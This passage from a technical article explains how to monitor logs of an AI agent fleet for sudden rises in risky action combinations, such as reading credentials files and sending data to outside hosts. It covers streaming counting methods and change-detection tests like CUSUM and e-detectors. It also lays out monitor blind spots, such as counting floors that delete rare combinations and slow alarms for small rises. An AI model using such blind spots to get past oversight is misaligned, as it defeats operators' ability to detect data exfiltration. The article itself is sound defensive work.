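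The max-frequency also falls slowly after a surge. Suppose the credentials pair occurs 8 times a day for ten days and then returns to 2. Ten days later, the window that reaches back to the start of the surge still averages 5 a day, and after 50 normal days it averages 3. The decayed score with c = 1/50,000 would fall to the equivalent of 3 a day about eight days after the surge ended. If a second surge followed within a month or so, the first could keep the max-frequency high enough to hide much of the second.

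## Counting many combinations in limited memory

A decayed score is a single number, but a monitor needs one for every combination it counts, and even 100 action types give millions of combinations. Several methods save memory by deleting or merging scores, but they all lose information about rare combinations, which is the information a safety monitor most needs. Designers should therefore first check whether the monitor needs to save memory at all.

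### When exact counting is affordable

Forward decay needs only one 8-byte number per combination, so with 100 broad action types, the scores for all 4,950 pairs fit in 40 kilobytes. The table shows how the total grows.

| Action types | All pairs | All triples | All sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 KB | 1.3 MB | 31 MB |
| 1,000 | 4 MB | 1.3 GB | 331 GB |
| 10,000 | 400 MB | 1.3 TB | 3.3 PB |

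Computing time is not a problem either. Even with busy sessions, counting triples would take 40 million updates a day, or about 470 a second, which one ordinary computer can handle easily.

Memory becomes a problem when the action types are narrow. If each outside host and each sensitive file has its own type, a fleet could have 10,000 types. Counts for every possible pair would still fit in memory, but counts for every possible triple would not. Reserving space for every combination also wastes some of it, because most combinations never occur. *Frequent Itemsets*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets* by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, compares two ways of storing pair counts. A full array has a place for every possible pair in a fixed order, so it stores only the counts. A list includes only the pairs that have occurred, but it needs three numbers for each pair, two to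 identify the actions and one for the count. The list is therefore smaller if fewer than a third of the possible pairs occur.

Another exact method, from *Mining frequent itemsets over data streams using efficient window sliding techniques* (Li and Lee, 2009), stores the sessions themselves in compressed form. It keeps a row of bits for each action type, with one bit per session in a sliding window. The bit is 1 if the session contains the action. To count a combination, the program counts the positions where the rows for all its actions have a 1. In one example from the paper, with a window of three sessions, the row for *b* is 111 and the row for *c* is 110, so two sessions contain both. When a new session arrives, the program shifts every row one place to the left, which drops the oldest session.

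For the example fleet, the rows for two months of sessions with 100 action types would take 7.5 megabytes. An investigator could then get the exact past count of any combination, including a set of six actions that nobody had thought to watch. Adding up the decayed weights of the matching sessions would also give the combination's decayed score. The rows don't record the order of actions or show which combinations to check. With 10,000 types, they would take only 750 megabytes, but checking every triple for a rise would require 167 billion separate counts.

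Exact counting is therefore better for pairs and triples of broad types. Approximate methods are useful when there are thousands of narrow types, combinations are longer, or the stream is much busier than this one.

### The decaying-window method for sets

The method in *Mining of Massive Datasets* keeps decayed scores only for combinations that have occurred recently. When a new session arrives, the monitor takes these steps:

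1. Multiply every stored score by 1 − c.
2. Add 1 to the score of every stored combination that the session contains.
3. Start a score of 1 for each single action in the session that has no score.
4. Start a score of 1 for a larger combination in the session if it has no score and all its *immediate subsets* already had scores before the session arrived. These are the sets that remain after removing one action.
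5. Delete every score below 1/2, the *counting floor*.

The fourth step is needed because a session with 20 actions has over a million subsets, and starting a score for each would fill the memory. The step relies on the rule that a combination is never more frequent than its parts. The floor has to be below 1 because every new score starts at 1, and a higher floor would delete it immediately.

This example applies the method to five short sessions. R stands for "read credentials file", S for "send data to outside host", D for "delete file" and T for "run tests". To make the scores change quickly, the example uses a decay constant of 1/4, which is much larger than a real monitor would use.

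| Session | Actions | Single actions | Pairs | Triple RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T: 1 | none | none |
| 2 | R, S, D | R, S, D: 1 each; T: 0.75 | none | none |
| 3 | R, S, D | R, S, D: 1.75 each; T: 0.56 | RS, RD, SD: 1 each | none |
| 4 | R, S, D | R, S, D: 2.31 each; T falls to 0.42, deleted | RS, RD, SD: 1.75 each | 1 |
| 5 | R, T | R: 2.73; S, D: 1.73 each; T: 1 | RS, RD, SD: 1.31 each | 0.75 |

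The triple occurs in sessions 2, 3 and 4, but the monitor starts scoring it only in session 4. By the end its stored score is 0.75, while its true decayed score is 1.73. The pair RT occurs in session 5 but gets no score, because the monitor deleted T in session 4 and had no score for it when session 5 arrived. Stored scores can be too low in this way, but they are never too high.

In general, a set of k never-seen actions that always occur together gets its first score at its k-th occurrence. *Frequent Itemsets* confirms this with a worked example in which single actions get their first scores at the first occurrence, pairs at the second, and so on up to the full set. The example assumes that the set recurs often enough to keep its subsets above the floor. The paper gives the spacing as once every 2/c sessions, which appears to be a misprint, because a score of 1 would fall to e⁻², or 0.14,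 in that time. Its stated minimum score of e^(−1/2), or 0.61, corresponds to once every 1/(2c) sessions.

The floor also limits how many single actions the monitor can hold. The weights of all past sessions add up to at most 1/c. If no session contains more than m distinct actions, each session contributes its weight to at most m scores, so the scores of all single actions add up to at most m/c. Each stored score is at least 1/2, so

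number of stored single actions ≤ (m/c) / (1/2) = 2m/c.

With m = 30 and c = 1/50,000, the limit for single actions is three million. That limit is irrelevant with only 100 action types, but it holds however many types exist and however long the log gets. A monitor that gave every file path its own type could not run out of memory for single actions, even if agents created new files for years. The same argument gives a limit of 43.5 million for pairs.

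### What the counting floor costs

With c = 1/50,000, a score of 1 falls below the floor after one half-life, which is about 34,700 sessions, or three and a half days. If a combination occurs once a week, the monitor deletes its score midway through each week and starts again from 1 at the next occurrence, so even after a year the score reflects only the latest occurrence.

The loss is worse if the actions in the combination are also rare. Suppose that about once a week, agents change a firewall rule and create a user account in the same session, and they hardly ever do either separately. Each week both single actions start with a score of 1, and the monitor deletes both scores before the next occurrence, so the pair never gets a score. By contrast, agents in the example fleet read credentials files in 40 sessions a day and send data to outside hosts in 500. Both actions always have scores,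 so the monitor would start scoring the credentials pair the first time it occurred.

Random gaps cause problems even for somewhat more common combinations. If a combination occurs every three days on average, there is a 32% chance after each occurrence that the next is more than 34,700 sessions away, and a new score of 1 would be lost in a gap that long. The credentials pair, which occurs in 2 sessions a day, is safe because its score averages 10 and only about one in a thousand of its occurrences is followed by such a gap.

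Deletions can make a single action's stored score too low, but always by less than 1. Each deletion discards less than 1/2, and at least 34,700 sessions must pass before the same action can reach the floor again. By then all earlier losses have halved, so the total loss is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An error of 1 is equivalent to 0.2 sessions a day, which is negligible for a common action but could be the whole score of a rare one.

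When a rare combination suddenly becomes common, the monitor starts counting it. If three never-seen actions begin to occur together 8 times a day, the triple gets a score at the third occurrence, about six hours after the first. At one occurrence a day, this takes two days. Losing the baseline is more serious, because a monitor that has deleted the old scores can't distinguish a combination that used to occur once a week from one that had never occurred.

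Lowering the floor is the simplest way to reduce these losses. With a floor of 1/100, a single occurrence is kept for 23 days, but the limit on stored scores becomes 50 times higher. A smaller decay constant also preserves scores for longer but makes the monitor slower to react. The operator can avoid the problem for a few combinations known to be dangerous by giving them permanent counters.

### Estimating the missing past with estDec

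Chang and Lee (2003) also use decayed counts, but their method, estDec, estimates the occurrences that the program did not count. Chen's (2017) slides on the method, *Finding Recent Frequent Itemsets Adaptively over Online Data Stream*, list three numbers stored for each combination: the decayed count, the largest possible error in that count, and the number of the last session that contained the combination. The program creates an entry for each single action when it first occurs and never deletes it. It adds an entry for a larger combination only when the combination's estimated rate is above an *insertion threshold*. It estimates the combination's count as the lowest count among its immediate subsets, since the true count can't be higher.

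A new combination's starting count can be far higher than its true count. Suppose "read credentials file", at 40 sessions a day, has a decayed count of 200, and "send data to outside host" has 2,500. The two then occur together for the first time. The insertion threshold is 0.1%, equivalent to a count of 50. The lower of the two counts, 200, is above that, so the pair gets an entry. The program also treats a pair without an entry as having previously been below the threshold, which reduces the starting count to about 51. The pair has occurred once, but it starts with a count that normally means 10 sessions a day.

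The stored error is also 51, so the program records that the true count could be close to zero. The error then halves every three and a half days, like any other decayed quantity. A monitor that uses estDec should subtract the error before checking for a rise. Otherwise it may raise an alarm whenever two common actions first occur together.

The method also deletes any entry whose count falls below a threshold, which can make a combination with a constant rate seem to surge. If the threshold is 0.05%, equivalent to a count of 25, the count for a pair that occurs twice a day falls from 51 towards its true level of 10. After about five days the count drops below 25 and the program deletes the entry. When the pair next occurs, it gets a new entry with a count of 51, so it would seem to surge about every six days. A threshold well below 0.02% would prevent this, but the program would have to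 store more combinations.

Chen's slides report a similar trade-off for the insertion threshold, with lower values making the results more accurate but requiring more entries and processing time. There are other ways to estimate the starting count besides Chang and Lee's, and *Effect of Count Estimation in Finding Frequent Itemsets over Online Transactional Data* compares several.

### Lossy Counting

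*Approximate Frequency Counts over Data Streams* (Manku and Motwani, 2002) introduced Lossy Counting, which keeps counts without decay. The user chooses a permitted error ε, and the program divides the log into blocks of 1/ε sessions. For each stored combination, it keeps the number of occurrences since it made the entry and the largest number it could have missed before then. At the end of each block, it deletes every combination whose two numbers total less than the number of blocks so far.

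With ε = 0.01%, a block is one day of traffic in the example fleet. Suppose a pair first occurs on day 30, in two sessions. Its entry shows 2 counted occurrences and at most 29 missed ones, a total of 31. If the pair does not occur again, the program deletes the entry at the end of day 32. A combination must average about one occurrence a day to keep its entry, so one that occurs weekly would lose its entry after a day, even sooner than with a floor of 1/2.

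Cheng, Ke and Ng state in *A Survey on Algorithms for Mining Frequent Itemsets over Data Streams* that the method guarantees a stored count is never too high and is too low by at most εN, where N is the total number of sessions. After 60 days, εN is 60 occurrences. The error in the average rate is still at most 1 session a day, but the credentials pair would need ten days at its new rate to produce 60 extra occurrences.

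The error is much smaller for combinations that keep their entries, because the program counts every occurrence after an entry begins. The credentials pair, at 2 sessions a day, would probably keep an entry from the first few days. Subtracting yesterday's count from today's would then give the exact number of new occurrences and show the rise from 2 to 8. But if ε were 0.05%, the pair would keep losing its entry until the shift. Afterwards, the entry would contain only a count of occurrences since the shift and an upper limit of about 300 on the number missed before it, when the true number was about 120.

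Cheng and colleagues give an example of how discarding infrequent combinations can make a program miss a frequent one. In their log of 15 sessions, a combination is frequent if it occurs at least nine times. The pair *ac* occurs in two of the first five sessions, two of the next five and all of the last five, so it is frequent. A program that kept only combinations that were already frequent would have discarded the first four occurrences, counted five and missed the pair. A small ε avoids this by keeping less frequent combinations too, but it needs more memory and processing time.

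### Space-Saving and the Count-Min sketch

Two other methods fix the amount of memory in advance. *Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams*, by Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi, describes one of them, Space-Saving, which uses k counters, each labelled with a combination. When a combination without a counter occurs and no counter is free, the program gives it the counter with the lowest count and adds 1 to that count. For example, if the only two counters are A at 5 and B at 3, the first occurrence of C replaces B and gives C a count of 4.

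Counts in Space-Saving are never too low, but they can be too high by as much as the lowest count. The k counters add up to the total number of occurrences, so the lowest count is at most that total divided by k. Cafaro and colleagues give this limit on the error.

For combinations, the total is much larger than the number of sessions. A session with 30 action types contains 435 pairs, so 10,000 such sessions add 4.35 million to the total. A time-fading version adds each occurrence's forward-decay weight instead of 1, and the error limit becomes the decayed total divided by k. With c = 1/50,000, the decayed total for pairs is 435 × 50,000, or about 21.8 million. By this limit, keeping the error in the credentials pair's score below 5, which is equivalent to one session a day, would take 4.35 million counters, while counting all pairs exactly takes 4,950. Space-Saving would also be exact with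 4,950 counters, because it would never have to reassign a pair's counter.

The *Count-Min sketch* saves memory by not storing the names of combinations. It uses a grid of counters. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that scatters names across the columns, assigns each combination one cell in every row. When a combination occurs, the program adds 1 to each of its cells. To estimate the combination's count, the program takes the lowest value in those cells. Suppose the credentials pair has occurred twice and the grid has two rows. If other pairs have added 300 to its cell in the first row and 5 to its cell in the second, the cells contain 302 and 7, and the estimate is 7.

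The estimate is never too low. If the sketch has e/ε columns (e ≈ 2.718) and ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up, the estimate is too high by at most ε times the total, with probability at least 1 − δ. Keeping the error in the credentials pair's score below 5 with 99% probability would take 11.8 million columns and 5 rows, or 59 million cells. These figures are for the worst case, and the typical error is smaller when a few pairs account for most of the total. The sketch also allows subtraction, so it can follow a sliding window, but finding which combinations are rising requires a separate list of combinations to check.

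Cafaro and colleagues combine the two methods with forward decay by putting a small Space-Saving list in every cell of the grid, so the program can recover the names of the most common items. In their tests it was faster, smaller and more accurate than λ-HCount, an earlier time-fading variant of the Count-Min sketch. But they designed it to find items that make up a large share of the stream. Even after the shift, the credentials pair would account for only 8 of the 4.35 million pair occurrences each day, or 0.0002%, so it would rarely be the most common pair in a cell.

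Undercounting a combination delays or prevents an alarm, while overcounting it can cause a false one. False alarms are especially a risk when a combination takes over another's counter, because its count then appears to jump from zero to the other's total.

### The counting floor and the alarm threshold

The counting floor determines which scores stay in memory. The monitor raises an alarm when a test statistic reaches the *alarm threshold*, so this threshold determines what people see. An operator who wants fewer alarms should change only the alarm threshold.

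Suppose an operator wants fewer alarms about combinations with small scores and raises the floor to 15. The monitor deletes the credentials pair, whose score is about 10. When the pair next occurs, it starts at 1, which is below 15, so the monitor deletes it again. This continues after the shift, so the pair never approaches the 40 it would otherwise reach and cannot trigger an alarm. If the operator had raised the alarm threshold instead, the monitor would have kept recording the rise, and anyone could have seen it later by lowering the threshold.

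*Frequent Itemsets* describes a way to use a floor above 1. The monitor first counts combinations in a large sample of past sessions. A combination that occurs in t of the sample's b sessions gets a starting score of t/(bc). In two months of the example fleet's sessions, the credentials pair occurs 120 times, so its starting score is 120/12 = 10, which is its normal score. With a floor of 5, the pair would stay in memory. A new combination still could not enter memory by occurring in the stream, so the textbook recommends repeating the count on fresh samples. If the operator did this once a week, a new combination could surge for up to a week before the monitor had any score for it.

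Keeping only the most frequent combinations from each day also saves memory, but it can miss those that are most frequent overall. *Streaming Algorithms for Pattern Discovery over Dynamically Changing Event Sequences* (Patnaik, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ordered sequences. The two most frequent sequences over four batches of data occur 35 and 34 times in total, but neither is among the top two in any single batch. The paper proves that an exact list of the top k sequences over m batches requires keeping every sequence whose count in a batch is within 2(m − 1)Δ of the k-th highest, where Δ is the largest change in any sequence's count from one batch to the next. With seven daily batches and changes of up to 6, this margin is 72. A larger jump widens the margin, so the program has to keep more sequences when behaviour changes suddenly. Even an exact list would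 be of little use for the credentials pair, which occurs in only 8 sessions a day and ranks far from the top.

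## Telling a sudden rise from a high count

A fixed threshold on the rate is the simplest alarm rule, but no threshold separates sudden rises from high counts, because the rule ignores what is normal for each combination. Suppose the monitor reports every combination that occurs in at least 1% of sessions, which is 100 sessions a day. It will report "reads a file and edits a file" every day, at 6,000 sessions a day, but the credentials pair could rise tenfold, from 2 sessions a day to 20, without being reported. Lowering the threshold to 0.08% would catch a rise to 8 a day, but the monitor would then also report every combination that normally occurs at least 8 times a day.

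### Why a ratio is not enough

Dividing today's count by the baseline adjusts for how often a combination normally occurs, but the ratio is unstable when counts are low. A combination that averages one occurrence in ten days has a ratio of at least 10 on any day it occurs. A monitor that watched 1,000 such combinations and raised an alarm at a ratio of 4 would raise about 95 false alarms a day. A combination that had never occurred before would have no ratio, because its baseline would be zero.

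A better measure also considers how many occurrences lie behind the ratio. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, use one to find gamma-ray bursts, which reach a satellite as a brief excess of photons over a varying background. If E is the expected count and x is a higher observed count, the strength of the evidence in standard deviations is approximately

√(2 × [x ln(x/E) − (x − E)]).

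| Expected count | Observed count | Ratio | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 6.6 |

One of the two tenfold rises is far stronger evidence of a shift than the other, and the 50% rise in a common combination is far stronger evidence than the fourfold rise in a rare one.

Like a sliding window, this formula has the drawback that someone has to choose the length of the period it tests. One day at 8 sessions gives 3.2 standard deviations, and two days at that rate give 4.5. In the first four years of the Fermi satellite's burst monitor, 135 of its 953 detections came from window lengths that an earlier instrument's software didn't check.

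### The cumulative sum test

The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, doesn't require choosing a window. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a rise, updated daily, and restarts from zero whenever the total would fall below zero. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to single agent runs, but it works equally well on daily counts for a fleet.

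The test compares two explanations of each day's count, a normal rate of 2 a day and a raised rate of 8. If occurrences are independent and rare, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of x occurrences is e^(−λ) λˣ / x! when the average is λ. Dividing the probability at λ = 8 by the probability at λ = 2 gives e^(−6) × 4ˣ. The logarithm of this ratio is the day's evidence for the raised rate:

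step = x ln 4 − 6 = 1.386x − 6.

A day with five or more occurrences therefore raises the sum, and a day with four or fewer lowers it. For any baseline λ and any rise by a factor of μ, the step is x ln μ − λ(μ − 1). The rule for updating the sum S is

new S = max(0, old S + 1.386x − 6).

The average step is 1.386 × 2 − 6 = −3.2 before the shift and 1.386 × 8 − 6 = +5.1 after it, so the sum stays near zero until the rate rises and then climbs steeply.

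Nobody knows which day a shift begins, so the test uses the starting day that gives the highest total. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, a tutorial on such tests, show that the floor at zero does this automatically. If the days counted so far add up to a negative total, leaving them out gives a higher one, so the test drops them and starts again from zero. Besides the baseline, the monitor needs to store only one number per combination.

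Without the floor, two normal months would take the sum to about −194. The pair would then have to occur 8 times a day for 38 days to bring the sum back to zero. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, found a similar problem in AI agents that store past solutions and keep a tally of how often each one works. Tallies with no limit on accumulated credit left about half of 156 outdated solutions in use at the end of a test, compared with 2% for a CUSUM. The tallies also gave successes and failures equal weight, so the missing limit was not the only cause.

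Here is the test applied to an invented ten-day series in which day 4 is busy by chance and the shift starts on day 7. The alarm threshold is 9.21.

| Day | Sessions with the pair | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 2 | −3.23 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −4.61 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | +5.09 | 5.09 |
| 8 | 9 | +6.48 | 11.57 (alarm) |
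| 9 | 7 | +3.70 | 15.27 |
| 10 | 8 | +5.09 | 20.36 |

The busy fourth day has no effect after day 5. The alarm comes at the end of day 8, the second day of the shift.

### False alarms and delay

The *average run length* of such a test is the mean time between false alarms when nothing has changed, and its *detection delay* is the mean time from the start of a shift to the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both.

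The threshold of 9.21 is ln(10,000), which guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 days. Wang and Xie's proof uses the fact that e raised to the sum is a likelihood ratio, whose average stays at 1 as long as nothing has changed. The chance that the sum climbs from zero to a threshold b before it falls back is therefore at most e^(−b), which is 1 in 10,000 here. Each run from zero takes at least a day, so false alarms are on average at least 10,000 days apart.

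After the shift, the sum gains about 5.1 a day, so the delay is approximately

ln(average run length) / 5.1 = 9.21 / 5.1 = 1.8 days.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, making false alarms rarer adds little delay. An average run length of 100,000 days adds less than half a day to the delay. As Wang and Xie explain, no test with the same average run length can have a much shorter worst-case average delay, at least when the run length is long and both rates are known.

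The approximation ignores that counts arrive once a day and that the sum usually overshoots the threshold. An exact calculation for the credentials pair gives an average delay of about 2.5 days, with an alarm by the end of the second day 55% of the time. The overshoot also makes false alarms rarer than the guarantee requires, with an average gap between them closer to 60,000 days. Even an average gap of 10,000 days would mean an almost 4% chance of a false alarm in any one year. That is the chance for a single combination, so a monitor that watches thousands needs a further correction.

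All these figures depend on a correct baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors on conversations in which a model's answers gradually got worse. The decline began with the first turn, so the detectors had no healthy period to learn a baseline from. Even in a version of the experiment without this background decline, detectors tuned on one model did poorly on two others. CUSUM caught 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on a different measure caught 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 stable conversations. Conversations this short give a detector much less data than a fleet's log, but the poor transfer is a reason to set a separate baseline for each combination and each fleet.

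### When the rise is smaller than expected

The step of 1.386x − 6 assumes a rise to 8 a day. If the pair instead rises to r a day, the average step is 1.386r − 6, which is positive only when r is above 4.33. At 5 a day, the delay is about 10 days. At 4 a day, the average step is −0.45, so the sum tends to drift back to zero even though the rate has doubled. An alarm then depends on a chance run of busy days, and the average delay is about 34 days.

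Zhou and colleagues prove that the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length when the average step after the change is positive, with the square of that logarithm when the step is zero, and with a power of the run length when it is negative. In the last case, reducing false alarms lengthens the delay far more. Their proof covers independent scores with an upper limit. Daily counts have no such limit, but the same reasoning applies.

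Badly chosen weights can make detection much slower. A tally that adds 1 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success, with a floor at zero, is equivalent to a CUSUM for a jump in the failure rate from 5% to 95%. When the rate rose only to 25%, adding 7 for each failure instead of 1 detected the change 5.7 times faster if false alarms were about 160,000 uses apart, and 13 times faster if they were about 3 million apart.

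The operator should therefore design the test for the smallest rise worth catching. For a doubling to 4 a day, the step is 0.693x − 2. With the same threshold, the test takes about 12 days to detect a rise to 4 a day and about 2.6 days to detect a rise to 8. Compared with the original design, it detects the smaller rise about three weeks sooner and the larger one less than a day later.

A monitor can also run both sums side by side. Adding ln 2 (0.69) to each threshold keeps the original guarantee on false alarms. Ward and colleagues compute the CUSUM for every possible size of rise at once, using half the computation of the usual method of checking a set of window lengths. Wang and Xie describe the *adaptive CUSUM*, which estimates the new rate from recent counts as it runs.

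### Alternatives and their assumptions

CUSUM needs a known baseline, a target rise and a probability distribution for the counts. Other methods relax some of these requirements.

A *control limit* on the decayed score requires the least extra work, because the monitor already stores the score. With c = 1/50,000, the credentials pair's score normally averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a limit four standard deviations above the average is 18.9. The expected score crosses that limit after 1.8 days at 8 sessions a day, or 11 days at 4 a day. These delays are close to those of the two CUSUM designs, and the operator doesn't have to choose a target rise. But the operator must still know the baseline and choose a memory length, and there is no simple formula for the average run length because successive scores share most of their history. Estimates based on a normal curve would also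 understate the number of false alarms, since a rare combination's score strays further above its average than below it.

*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither a baseline nor a target rise. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. The program keeps a window of recent sessions and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the rates in the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part and reports a change. In the strictest version, the permitted difference is

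√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of sessions in the two parts, n is their total and δ is the permitted probability of a false cut. This bound assumes only that the sessions are independent and that each contributes a value between 0 and 1. It is far too cautious for rare combinations. Detecting a change from 0.02% to 0.08% would take tens of millions of sessions in each part. A version that uses the observed variance would detect the change in about a week or less, still more slowly than CUSUM.

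Kleinberg's burst model, from *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002), is better for working out afterwards when a surge began. It assumes that the log switches between a normal state and one or more burst states, each with its own rate, and it applies a penalty for every switch to a higher state. It then finds the sequence of states that best fits the counts after subtracting the penalties. If the normal rate is 2 a day and the burst rate is 8, labelling a day with a count of x as part of a burst improves the fit by almost exactly 1.386x − 6, the same quantity as the CUSUM step. In the standard setting, the penalty for entering a burst is the logarithm of the number of periods, or 2.3 for ten days. In the ten-day series, labelling day 4 as a burst would improve the fit by only 0.93, so it stays normal. Labelling days 7 to 10 as a burst improves the fit by 20.36, so the model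 dates the burst from day 7. However, the model gives no guarantee about false alarms, and later days can change the labels of earlier ones.

*E-detectors*, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, introduced, do guarantee an average run length, and under much weaker assumptions than CUSUM. Imagine a gambler who adds one unit of money each day and bets that the next count will be high. The odds are fair at best as long as nothing has changed, so after n days the gambler's average wealth is at most n. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 10,000, the average time to a false alarm must be at least 10,000 days. Formally, an e-detector is a quantity M that never becomes negative and whose average, at any stopping time chosen without knowledge of the future, is at most the average of that time. One way to compute it is

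new M = L × (old M + 1),

where L is the result of the day's bet and must average at most 1, given everything that has happened so far.

For the credentials pair, L = 0.2 + 0.4x is a valid bet because L averages at most 1 if each day's expected count is at most 2, whatever the distribution of the counts. The bet grows more slowly than a Poisson likelihood ratio when the rate rises, so the average delay is about eight days instead of 2.5. Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on basketball scores, which no standard distribution fits well. Their detector, which averages at least 1,000 games between false alarms, found the Cleveland Cavaliers' improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

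*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) proposes methods of this type for monitoring generative AI, because ordinary CUSUM thresholds depend on the distribution before the change being known or simple. An e-detector still needs an upper limit on the normal rate, so a moving baseline remains a problem.

### Change detection for frequent sets

These tests start from existing counts. *Mining Frequent Itemsets in Time-Varying Data Streams* (Tao and Özsu, 2009) combines counting and change detection in one program, TWIM, which keeps a list of frequent combinations up to date as behaviour changes. It also keeps counters for *candidates*, combinations somewhat below the threshold for being frequent. A short window determines how often the program updates its lists, and a longer one supplies the counts for the candidates. At each update, the program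 adds candidates that have crossed the threshold to the frequent list, then creates new candidates by combining these additions with the combinations already on it.

A longer version of *Mining Frequent Itemsets in Time-Varying Data Streams* gives the test results. The tests used two artificial streams of 50,000 records each, with patterns that changed every 10,000 records. Each change took 4,000 records to complete in one stream and 800 in the other. A combination counted as frequent if it appeared in at least 0.8% of records, and as a candidate if it appeared in at least 0.5%. The table shows *recall*, the share of truly frequent combinations that each program found, and *precision*, the share of reported combinations that were truly frequent. Each range covers the five changes.

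| Program | Recall, slow changes | Recall, fast changes | Precision, both streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWIM | 0.88–0.93 | 0.88–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sliding window | 0.74–0.86 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.93 |
| FDPM, which has a fixed number of counters | 0.60–0.82 | 0.53–0.87 | 0.64–0.93 |
| Lossy Counting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32–0.66 |

FDPM and Lossy Counting mostly got worse with each change because they kept counting old records. TWIM did not, but its results depended on its settings. Its recall after the first fast change was 0.99 with windows of 200 and 1,000 records, but 0.78 with windows of 1,000 and 4,000.

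TWIM's perfect precision was probably measured against the frequencies observed in the stream, not the underlying rates, because a combination with a true rate of 0.7% would reach 0.8% of a 1,500-record window by chance about one time in three.

For safety monitoring, the larger problem is that TWIM still uses a fixed threshold, so it reports a move from 0.79% to 0.81% as a change but misses a rise from 0.02% to 0.08%. At the tested settings, the credentials pair would have to appear in 50 sessions a day even to become a candidate. TWIM's candidate list saves memory, but the method would need a test such as CUSUM to distinguish sudden rises from small moves across the threshold.

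### When one user launches hundreds of sessions

The Poisson distribution assumes that sessions are independent, but one user can start hundreds of similar sessions with a script. If 200 of them read a credentials file and send data out, the CUSUM step for that day is 271, almost 30 times the alarm threshold. The activity may be worth investigating, but it reflects one user's decision rather than a change across the fleet.

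Small clusters of sessions also cause false alarms. Suppose the credentials pair still averages 2 sessions a day, but they arrive in groups of four, one group every two days on average. Eight or more sessions would then occur on about one day in 11, compared with one day in 900 if sessions were independent. The CUSUM with a guarantee of 10,000 days would raise a false alarm about every 46 days.

Field data are often more variable than a Poisson distribution predicts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed how often test cars from four self-driving companies left autonomous mode. They measured the *dispersion*, which is the ratio of the counts' variance to the variance a Poisson distribution predicts. It was 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI, but close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox. Correcting for the extra variance changed one conclusion. Waymo's rate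 had seemed to be falling slightly, but the corrected trend was indistinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues call for similar models of clustering in the event logs of AI agents, for which there are few long-term field data.

The simplest correction is to divide each CUSUM step by the dispersion. For groups of four sessions, the dispersion is 4, and the divided step equals the step for a rise from 0.5 to 2 groups a day. This restores the guarantee of 10,000 days but quadruples the approximate delay to 7.2 days, because 8 sessions a day are only two independent events.

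The monitor can also count users instead of sessions, so that a script with 200 sessions adds only 1 to that day's count. This works for groups of any size, provided the log records who started each session. But a compromised account that leaks data 200 times would also add only 1, so the monitor should keep the session count as well.

The e-detector with L = 0.2 + 0.4x needs no correction for clusters as long as the expected count on each day is at most 2. A day with 200 sessions multiplies M by about 80, which would not normally take it to 10,000. Clusters that last several days are harder to handle, because if a script that ran yesterday will probably run again today, today's expected count is above 2 and the guarantee no longer holds. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors of language models should therefore look for changes in what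 is likely given the recent past, as well as in the overall rate. For a fleet, this would mean predicting today's count from the scripts already known to be running and testing only the excess.

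## Separating a change in the agent from a change in its work

An alarm on the credentials pair means that the pair has become more common in the log, but the agents may not have changed. An agent's *disposition* is what it would do if given the same task in the same surroundings. The rate of a combination depends on the agent's disposition, but also on the tasks, the tools and the logger, and any of these can change suddenly.

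### Causes outside the agent

Each of these changes would take the credentials pair from 2 sessions a day to 8 without any change in disposition.

| What changes | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The fleet grows from 10,000 to 40,000 sessions a day, with the pair still in 0.02% of them | Divide by the number of sessions |
| Time of week | Customers release software on Thursdays, so the pair occurs 8 times on Thursdays and once on every other day | Compare with earlier Thursdays |
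| Customers | Customers whose tasks often need both actions send more work | Compare within customer groups |
| Tools | A new upload tool reads the user's cloud credentials each time it runs, which happens in 6 sessions a day | Count the new tool's sessions separately |
| Logging | Engineers repair a logger that was losing half of all records, and so recorded only one pair in four | Run both loggers on the same sessions |

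Dividing by the number of sessions works only if the new sessions resemble the old ones. A similar division distorted England's COVID-19 monitoring, as Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*. The system compared positive tests in each local authority with total tests. In March 2021, secondary school pupils began regular rapid testing, so the total jumped and the share of positive tests fell. About a week later testing fell back, the share rose again, and more authorities received a red warning. Simms and colleagues then removed the total from the model and monitored case numbers alone.

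Suppose a fleet runs 10,000 sessions a day, and a pair of actions occurs in two of them. If a customer added 20,000 automatic health checks a day for two months, the pair's rate would fall to 2 in 30,000, and the baseline would fall with it. When the checks stopped, the rate would triple, even though the pair still occurred twice a day. The operator can avoid this by including in the total only sessions that could contain the pair.

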